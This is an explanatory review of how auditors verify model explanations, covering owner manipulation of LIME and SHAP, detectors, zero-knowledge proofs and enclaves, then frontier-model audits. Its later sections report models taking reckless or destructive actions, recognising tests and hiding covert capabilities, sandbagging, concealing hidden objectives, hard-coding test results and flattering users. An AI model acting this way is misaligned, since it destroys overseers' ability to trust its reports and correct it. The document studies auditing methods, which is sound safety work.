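Participants made many more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have followed the model, and the explanations may not have helped them notice its errors, but some cases may have been hard for both people and models. In an earlier experiment, fraud analysts were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them less accurate, and adding explanations as well recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

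#### Was approximation to blame?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the differences between versions come from their definitions and that approximation played little part. This is plausible for most versions but doubtful for two. The learned explainer's top feature differed from the reference almost half the time for the version based on altered cases, and more than a third of the time for the version based on similar cases. These two versions matched the reference worst and increased confidence the most.

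Eight versions are too few to show that inaccurate scores cause overconfidence, and the version based on averages matched much better but increased confidence almost as much. Still, participants did not become less confident when the scores were poor approximations. Every version used the same display, so they could not tell when the scores were inaccurate.

Better approximation alone might not have improved their decisions. The versions with a 90% match also produced no demonstrated gain in accuracy, and one of them used the zero baseline, which participants found the most confusing. No group saw exact Shapley values, so the study can't show whether better approximation would have helped.

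The task also differed from an audit, because participants judged one case at a time, while an auditor judges the model. An explanation that does not help someone recognise a fraudulent payment could still reveal that the model relies on a forbidden feature. The overconfidence is more likely to carry over to audits, since an auditor looking at a clear bar chart also cannot see how wrong it might be.

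### Separating errors in the estimate, the method and the reading

The attribution method itself can explain the tax result, since even exact scores for a perfect model can identify the wrong line. In the lending study, the main failure came from treating a description of the old model as instructions for building a better one. In the fraud study, participants became more confident but not measurably more accurate, and the scores for two of the versions were also poor estimates.

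People may also choose not to look at an explanation, in which case a more precise attribution does not help them. *Preference for explainable AI*, a study of high-stakes credit decisions, found that decision-makers strategically avoided explanations that would reveal racial or gender bias. They also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

Laboratory tests isolate errors in the method better than field tests do. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) applied LIME, SHAP and other methods to models that add up separate terms, so the correct contributions could be calculated from the formula without relying on imperfect tax audits or human judgement. All the methods eventually failed, especially when features interacted. But laboratory tests cannot show whether a correct explanation would change what an inspector does.

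Laboratory measures can also be poor predictors of what people find useful. One common measure is how quickly the model becomes less certain as features are removed in order of importance. In the fraud study, neither this measure nor any of the other standard ones was positively associated with how clear participants found an explanation or how confident they felt. Participants tended to feel less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

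A field test could separate the causes of missed errors by giving different groups different information. Suppose tax inspectors have time to check one line per return, and each return has one false line. They find it 40% of the time with sampled scores, 42% with exact scores, and 70% when told which line is false. Better approximation would then gain only 2 percentage points. Another 28 points would require a method that correctly identifies the false line, and the last 30 would depend on persuading inspectors to follow correct advice.

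## What can be verified when the model's owner may cheat

The studies so far assumed that whoever computed an explanation wanted it to be accurate. But a lender defending a refusal or a developer seeking approval for a release may prefer an explanation that looks harmless. The auditor then has to check whether the owner computed the explanation as described, and whether the model it explains is the one that makes the real decisions.

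### What the owner controls

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. In an adversarial setting, the owner can pick a convenient explanation without reporting any false numbers.

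The owner can cheat by choosing the explanation method that gives the most favorable result. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction by a boosted-tree model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. An exact version of SHAP gave a large score to age. A method based on counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would reverse the decision, gave its largest score to capital gains. The owner can also choose which counterfactuals to report. On a German credit data set with 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals, so a lender could mention those that involve income and leave out those that involve a more sensitive feature.

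The owner also sets the method's parameters, draws the random sample and picks the baseline. Changing the baseline can move nearly all of the attribution from one feature to another. A lender can also repeat a sampled calculation, like the one that drew pairs of orders, and report only the result it prefers.

The owner also chooses which model to use. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on data about diabetes patients. The two were about equally accurate and made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. A lender with two such models could use the one whose explanations suited it better. A more dishonest lender could answer the auditor's questions with a model it does not use for real decisions.

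Researchers have hidden a model's reliance on race or gender from both LIME and SHAP in experiments. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of these experiments with nearly identical results.

### How well detection works

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a detector for this kind of manipulation. The detector only needs to query the model. It checks how well each decision fits with the model's decisions on similar cases, then combines the results into one score for the whole model. A higher score suggests manipulation.

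They tested it on data about reoffending, German credit and crime rates in US communities. For each data set, they compared an unmanipulated model with one or two manipulated ones.

| Data | Explanation tool | Score, unmanipulated model | Scores, manipulated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Crime rates | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
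| Reoffending | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime rates | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With the right threshold, the detector catches every manipulated model and flags no unmanipulated ones. Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 works for SHAP, but LIME needs one between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer knew all the scores when they worked out these ranges, whereas an auditor has to set the threshold in advance. With LIME, a threshold of 0.10 would have wrongly flagged the unmanipulated reoffending model, and 0.13 would have missed both manipulated crime models.

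Three unmanipulated models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 63%, three tries would produce no false alarms 5% of the time. The models were simple rules that used one or two features, and all the manipulations were of the same type. An owner who knew about the detector might be able to evade it.

Carmichael and Scheirer also tried to repair the explanations by discarding the suspicious cases and recomputing. In one of the reoffending tests, manipulation reduced the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31.

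Chauhan and colleagues tried to make the explanations harder to manipulate by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined scores resisted weaker manipulations better than either method alone. But the manipulations were designed to fool LIME or SHAP, not the combination, so this is weak evidence that the combination is safer.

### The argument against owner-supplied explanations

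Even if a detector could catch every outright manipulation, the owner could still choose among legitimate explanation methods, baselines and models. Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom alone makes explanations unsuitable for adversarial settings.

Someone who receives an explanation may want to use it to contest a decision or improve their next application. A false explanation is useless for either purpose. People can learn to trust a human expert over time because an expert who keeps giving false explanations loses credibility, but a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it. The explanation may not even show whether the model has learned anything. On a breast cancer data set, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a classifier trained on random labels.

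Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single correct measure of how much each feature contributed. An examiner can rule out a method that ignores the model altogether, but cannot show which of two plausible explanations is true. The owner can therefore choose the one that is harder to contest.

Finally, an examiner needs to query the model to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. With that access, the examiner can test the decisions for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the owner's explanations are then useless.

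The last step is the easiest to dispute, because an honest explanation can show the examiner where to look. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries this saves when an auditor checks whether a model uses a particular feature. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and see whether the decision changes. If it changes for 1% of pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does.

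If the model is a linear classifier and the owner truthfully supplies the nearest counterfactual (the closest input that gets the opposite decision), the auditor needs only one query to tell whether the model uses a feature. The counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature stays the same only if its weight is zero. For decision trees, the explanation is the list of tests that the tree applied to the case. On a credit-default data set, the auditor needed an average of 17 queries with these explanations to discover that a tree with nine levels used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 without them. For a tree with 15 levels, the averages were 54 and 905.

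These savings disappear if the owner may be lying, because the auditor then has to verify the explanations. For example, an anchor explanation describes a range of cases around the applicant and gives the share that would get the same decision. Checking that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 queries, whereas testing 300 pairs directly takes 600. In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the owner is likely to lie, which supports Bordt and colleagues' conclusion for that case.

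The objection applies only to explanations that the owner supplies. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but say that what matters is who designs and runs them. An auditor who chooses the baseline and computes the Shapley values is doing what Bordt and colleagues recommend. The auditor may still choose an unsuitable baseline, but would not do so to protect the lender.

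Bordt and colleagues add that a regulator who wants to leave owners no discretion would have to forbid black-box models and require ones people can read directly. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this with a dishonest owner.

### Checking explanations without querying the model

Refused loan applicants who compare their letters have only the decisions and explanations the lender sent them, and cannot query its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters they would need to tell whether the explanations match the model.

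They treat an explanation as a claim about a group of similar cases. For applicant $x$, it consists of a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that should predict the decisions of the model $f$ throughout that region. An anchor has this form, as when a lender says that it refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000 and owes more than $10,000. LIME's linear fit has it approximately. The local error is the share of cases in the region for which the rule is wrong:

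$$L(x)=P\big(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big)$$

The auditor sets a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if its local error reaches that limit. The auditor then tries to estimate the share of bad explanations using $n$ randomly drawn applicants and the decisions and explanations they received.

The auditor can test an explanation only against other applicants who fall inside its region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population that the smallest region covers. If $\lambda$ is 1%, a sample of 10,000 people contains about 100 from that region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, the sample will usually contain none.

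#### The two bounds

Let $\epsilon_2$ be the error the auditor allows in the estimated share of bad explanations, let $\epsilon_1$ be the relative leeway in the limit $\gamma$, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure fails at least a third of the time whenever

$$n\;\le\;\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

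Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. When $\epsilon$ is small, the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, $\gamma$ to be below one-third, and $\lambda$ to be smaller than $\epsilon_2^2$. It also requires a technical condition on the data, which holds if at least one feature varies continuously.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that succeeds if it has enough applicants. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number it needs is at most

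$$\frac{1}{\lambda(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2}+\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}$$

The procedure splits the applicants into two groups and uses the decisions in one group to test the explanations given to the other. The first term is 100,000 when $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ are all 10%, and a million when $\lambda$ drops to 1%. If the auditor allows an error of one percentage point, the second term is only 10,000.

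The lower bound describes a worst case, so an auditor may still succeed when the regions are small. Its constants also put the guaranteed minimum far below $1/\lambda$, so it is more useful for predicting how the required sample size grows than for choosing one. The upper bound can be too pessimistic because it depends on the smallest region, so one applicant with a tiny region raises it even if everyone else's explanation is easy to check.

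#### An example with 20 features

To show how small the regions can become, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres, with a third of the cases on each. The model gives one decision for the middle sphere and the opposite decision for the other two. An explanation for a case on the outer sphere is a ball around that case and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat boundary.

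In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them well. In a very small ball they look almost flat, but the ball contains very few cases. The theorem states that, with $d$ features, either the rule is wrong for at least one-sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data.

| Features | Largest share of the data that a linear explanation with an error below 1/6 can cover |
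|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 |

With 20 features, the limit is $3^{-19}$, or less than one case in a billion. An auditor who drew a million cases at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one from the region.

Useful regions can be much larger in real loan data than in data on nested spheres, because features such as income and debt tend to be correlated and a model may treat large groups of applicants alike. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features. They expect the worst problems with images, where an explanation often applies to little beyond the one picture it describes. They base this expectation on published examples, not on measurements of $\lambda$.

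#### Shapley values and stronger access

The theorem does not cover Shapley values, because they specify neither a region nor a rule for predicting other people's decisions. For the same reason, an auditor with a collection of letters can check even less. In the credit example, the scores have to add up to 0.70. A lender could report 0.40 for income, 0.30 for debt and zero for postcode, and the total would still be correct.

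Explanations that pass the test can also mislead. If income and postcode are closely related, a rule that mentions only income may predict nearly every decision of a model that uses postcode. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low local error as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Small regions are much less of an obstacle if the auditor can choose the queries, because the auditor can then make up realistic applicants inside a region and get the model's decisions on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such queries estimate one explanation's local error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that doing so requires an independent auditor with more access to the model.

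### Proving that an explanation was computed as specified

ExpProof lets a lender prove how it computed an explanation while keeping its model secret. Yadav and colleagues designed it in response to Bordt and colleagues' argument. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the weights from it, but the lender cannot later substitute different ones. The lender also commits to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the lender either publishes the LIME settings or commits to them too.
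2. The applicant sends their details, together with a random number of their own.
3. The lender adds the two numbers and feeds the sum into a fixed scrambling function (a hash function), whose output determines the altered copies that LIME needs. The lender chose its number before seeing the applicant's, and the applicant never sees the lender's, so neither can steer the result.
4. The lender runs the model on the applicant's details and on the altered copies. It fits LIME's linear model and reports the decision and the features with the largest coefficients.
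5. The lender generates a proof that the decision and all the other outputs came from the committed weights, that the copies came from the combined random number, and that the reported features follow from a correct fit.
6. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The commitment stops the lender from explaining a different model, and the shared randomness stops it from rerunning LIME until the result looks harmless.

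ExpProof checks the linear fit with a shortcut, because repeating every calculation inside the proof would take too long. A companion calculation gives a lower bound on the error of the best possible fit. If that bound is 0.510 and the lender's fit has an error of 0.512, that error is at most 0.002 above the lowest possible, and the software does not need to search for the best fit.

#### Cost

For small neural networks and standard LIME with 300 altered copies, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most 13 kilobytes. The table gives proof times and sizes for the version of LIME that Yadav and colleagues consider most practical, which does not weight the copies by distance. The table also includes BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there, to avoid an empty explanation when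 everyone near the applicant gets the same decision.

| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

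At 1.5 minutes each, 1,000 explanations would take the lender 25 hours to produce one after another. Yadav and colleagues used a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but they did not deliberately spread the work across the processors.

The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand parameters in total. The forests had five or six trees, and the data sets had 14 to 23 features. The proof software cannot handle ordinary decimal numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. A lender would have to use the rounded model for real decisions too, or the proof would describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

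#### What the proof leaves open

ExpProof proves only that the lender computed LIME correctly. If the lender commits to a neighbourhood so narrow that debt appears to have no effect, as in the earlier LIME example, the applicant receives a valid proof of a misleading explanation. Someone other than the lender should therefore choose the settings.

In *ExpProof*, Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions but produce harmless-looking explanations, and then commit to that model. Preventing this would require a separate proof about how the lender trained the model. They see ExpProof as one necessary part of a trustworthy system, which would also need explanations that are faithful and hard to manipulate.

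### Other ways to give an auditor access

An auditor has several alternatives to a zero-knowledge proof, and they differ mainly in whom or what the auditor has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor runs the explanation method by querying the owner's model | That the answers come from the real model | Model runs |
| The auditor receives the model, code and training data | That the owner uses the same model outside the audit | Expert time, and the owner's secrecy |
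| The auditor's code and the model run together in a secure enclave | The maker of the chip | Up to about twice the computing time |
| The owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | More than 100,000 times the computing time, for a very small model |

#### Auditor-run computation

An auditor who runs the explanation method chooses the baseline and draws the random orders. The sampling bounds for Shapley values then apply as stated, because nobody has picked among several runs. But the owner supplies the model's outputs. In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues point out that if every answer comes from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. They suggest that the owner give the model to a trusted third party to answer the queries.

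Records of real decisions give some protection against a substituted model. Suppose the substitute disagrees with the real model on 6% of applicants, the same rate as between the two diabetes models. If an auditor includes 50 randomly chosen past applications in the queries and compares the answers with the recorded decisions, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This can catch a careless substitution, but not an owner who recognises the past applicants and looks up the old answers.

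#### Full access

An auditor who has the model, source code and training data can check that the explanation software works as the owner says, retrain the model with other settings, and compute alternative explanations, including by patching a language model's components.

Bordt and colleagues warn that the owner keeps some discretion even when an examiner has full access. If a lender's chosen architecture and training data give accurate predictions, an examiner may find it hard to argue that the lender should have chosen differently, even though those choices affect the explanations. Examining a system built by a large team may also take more people and money than the auditor has.

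#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or alter it. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The auditor could load the explanation code into the enclave, the owner could load the model, and only the results would come out.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) collects overhead figures for enclaves and several other techniques. In older papers on two image networks, enclaves took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation. Part of this slowdown arose because early enclaves had only 90 to 256 megabytes of protected memory, a limit that newer server chips have largely removed. The main weakness of enclaves is that a flaw in the chip, or an attacker who can infer secrets from the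 chip's physical behaviour, could compromise both the model's secrecy and the results.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs for larger models

Scaramuzza and colleagues also measured how long it takes to prove a single prediction without an explanation. For a logistic regression with 110 parameters, the prediction took about 5 millionths of a second and the proof about 0.6 seconds. For an image network with 3.5 million parameters, the proof took 7.8 seconds. LIME with 300 altered copies needs 301 predictions, so proving one explanation for the image network would take about 39 minutes at that rate.

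These figures are a poor basis for estimating how long verification would take for a frontier model. The proof time was almost the same for image networks with 0.4 million and 3.5 million parameters, which Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute to the software padding every calculation to the same fixed size. A larger model may not fit within that size. The largest language model in their comparison had 7 billion parameters and took 22 seconds to produce one token. That result came from a different technique, in which several parties share the computation and hidden test inputs catch cheating only with some probability.

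Proofs may also lose their value as evidence over time. The commitments in ExpProof depend on a mathematical problem that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this kind of risk when audit evidence has to last five to ten years. For longer periods, they recommend proofs built on hash functions, which are larger and slower to verify.

#### The model in use after the audit

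An owner can pass an audit with one model and then use another. Regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had done something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions under test conditions. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Their proofs concern the model the owner committed to, which may not be the one customers encounter. Full access doesn't solve this if the auditor sees only the model's files. An enclave can close the gap, but only if it also handles the real decisions and keeps reporting which model it is running.

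In ExpProof, the proof covers the applicant's own decision, so a lender that proved every decision could not secretly switch models. It takes less computation to record every decision in a log that the lender cannot alter later and require proofs for only a random sample. For the small logistic regression, proving one decision in 100 reduced the average time spent on proofs from about 600 milliseconds per decision to about 6.

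If the auditor picks that sample only after the lender has recorded its decisions, a lender that used a different model for 300 applicants would have about a 95% chance of being unable to prove at least one sampled decision, but a lender that did so for a single applicant would escape detection 99% of the time.

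## What explanations contribute to audits of frontier models

Cryptographic proofs have so far covered only explanations of very small models. For frontier models, outsiders depend largely on what the developer chooses to report. In its 2026 reports, Anthropic uses explanations of its models' internals both to find the causes of problems and, less directly, to support claims that the models are safe. An error in an explanation does little harm if researchers test whatever the explanation suggests, but it can do a lot of harm if they take an explanation that shows nothing suspicious as evidence that nothing is wrong.

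### Tracing a reply in Russian

One of Anthropic's newer methods is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Its verbaliser writes a text description of an activation, and its reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in a second language. Researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left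 the answer in the original language, so the NLA's accuracy no longer mattered.

The accuracy would matter if the text had shown nothing unusual. The reconstruction score measures how much of an activation the text captures overall, so a description can leave out something important and barely lower the score. Suppose the information "this is a test" accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length. A description that omits it could still allow a reconstruction that captures the other 99%. The simplified models in the bracket experiments had the same weakness.

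### Reckless actions and gradient attributions

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The card also reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while taking them.

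*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such analysis. It reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. This type of network breaks an activation down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers gave the features labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and used gradient attributions to identify which ones causally mattered.

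Gradient attributions are the same kind of shortcut as attribution patching, so they can miss an important feature because of saturation or cancellation. This is a small problem for the claim about Mythos 5. Testers had already seen the reckless actions, and missing a few other features would not undermine the claim that something is present inside the model.

The label is less reliable. A feature called "guilt" tends to be active on text about guilt. It might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the prompt contains a rule against that action. Changing the feature's activity and observing the effect on the model's behaviour would help separate these possibilities, as it did for the graphs Ameisen and colleagues tested. The Mythos Preview card contains at least one finding about effects on behaviour. *Overview*, from the same outside summary, reports that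 positive emotions inside the model made it act more impulsively, with less deliberation.

The gradient errors would be much more serious if someone used the same list of features to argue that a model had no hidden motive, because that argument would depend on the features that the shortcut had ranked low.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise the test without mentioning it. In the Opus 4.6 audit, NLAs revealed such cases.

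*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the NLA text indicated that Claude thought it was being evaluated. The figure was under 1% for conversations with real users.

The low figure for real users suggests that few of the 26% are false alarms. If the NLA had a 1% false alarm rate and caught every real case of awareness, the true rate on the coding problems would be about 25%. This assumes that false alarms are as rare on coding problems as in ordinary conversations, which may not be true.

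Neither figure puts an upper limit on how many cases the NLA missed. If it caught only half of the cases in which the model recognised a test, the true rate would be about 51%. To measure its miss rate, researchers would need a set of such cases identified by other means. Anthropic did check its audit findings with independent methods, but checking the cases an NLA found cannot show how many it missed.

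### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning roughly that a model pursues something its developer would object to. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including one for internal use only. Its central claim is that these models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them evade the oversight Anthropic relies on.

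Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The evidence for the central claim comes from tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. He thinks the NLA evidence gives some reassurance on this point.

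The explanation therefore supports a small but important part of the argument. The NLA readings give some reason to trust the capability tests, the tests support the claim about covert capabilities, and several other claims depend on that one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. A false negative in the NLA readings could weaken even parts of the argument where Anthropic doesn't mention NLAs. Anthropic lists among the limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

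The report also argues that unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is unlikely, partly because Anthropic's alignment assessment found none. Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness only partly undermines this assessment. Mowshowitz replies that evaluation awareness would undermine it much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The disagreement is about which models to consider. An assessment might be accurate for nearly all harmless models and still fail for most dangerous ones.

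### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process.

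Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

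Auditors can reasonably give capabilities the most weight. A model that cannot carry out a complicated sabotage plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, and testers can measure much of what it can do by setting it tasks. Safeguards and training reduce the risk only if they work, and the withheld examples were evidence that the monitoring worked less well than it appeared to.

METR therefore did not agree mainly because of an explanation of the models' internals. Explanations still matter indirectly, because a model that recognised the tests could underperform on purpose and look less capable than it is. An auditor who relies on a model's limited capabilities still needs some evidence that the model is not doing this.

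METR's earlier work had a similar emphasis. Its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 drew on public evidence, including the system card and outside research (METR, 2026). METR's own contributions were evaluations, including one that measured how long a software task the model could complete.

Wider access can lead a reviewer to question more specific claims. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

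In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. On this view, even a precise error rate for an explanation would be of limited use until the developer states exactly which claim the explanation supports.

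### Audits with a planted flaw

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a flaw into a model and asking others to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal that aim. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. In a later exercise by Taylor, Black and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

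Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that searches for the same flaw again already knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

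| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 35.5% |
| text completion, with generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| supplying the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | no | 30.9% |
| steering the model's activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

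The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or change activations helped most on the models that were easiest to audit. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On them, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. When the models had learned from example conversations instead, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. When the training against confessing was stronger, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

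Some individual results were much better. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed the agent towards AI policy, and it then questioned the model on that subject until the bias became clear. With two of the prompting tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs each.

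An accurate explanation did not always lead to the right answer. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features in these models related to the format of competition problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Tools can also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

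Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the internal tools before the agent could use it. The sparse autoencoder tool, for instance, discarded any position in the text where the active features did not seem to share a theme. The researchers adjusted the tools on 12 of the models, for which they knew the right answers. An auditor of a new frontier model has no such answers, and so could filter out the evidence that matters.

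NLAs have also done better than other tools on an automated benchmark with an intentionally misaligned model. Without seeing the model's training data, agents with NLAs found the flaw in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times as often as agents without them. NLAs are therefore a useful source of leads, but an agent's failure to find a flaw would be very little evidence that the model was safe.

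### Flaws that nobody planted

Suppose 10% of models of a certain type have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of the flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group in *AuditBench*, the chance falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which detection rate to use for a real audit.

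Auditors can't estimate that rate from planted flaws, because researchers plant behaviours they can describe in advance, which are not a random sample of the flaws that arise by accident. Even if they were, an auditor who found all 14 of the *AuditBench* behaviours could be 95% confident only that the method finds more than 81% of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small, readable part of the model, so a flaw that emerged gradually over ordinary training might be harder to find.

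The benchmark also gives little information about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted flaw and the agent always submits ten guesses. In a real audit, someone would have to work out whether any of the ten was true.

Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate implies, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. If every run had an independent 58% chance of success, five runs would find the flaw 99% of the time. But with chat alone, only 1 run in 16 found the flaw in the model that was sceptical of regulation. At that rate, five runs would find it 28% of the time.

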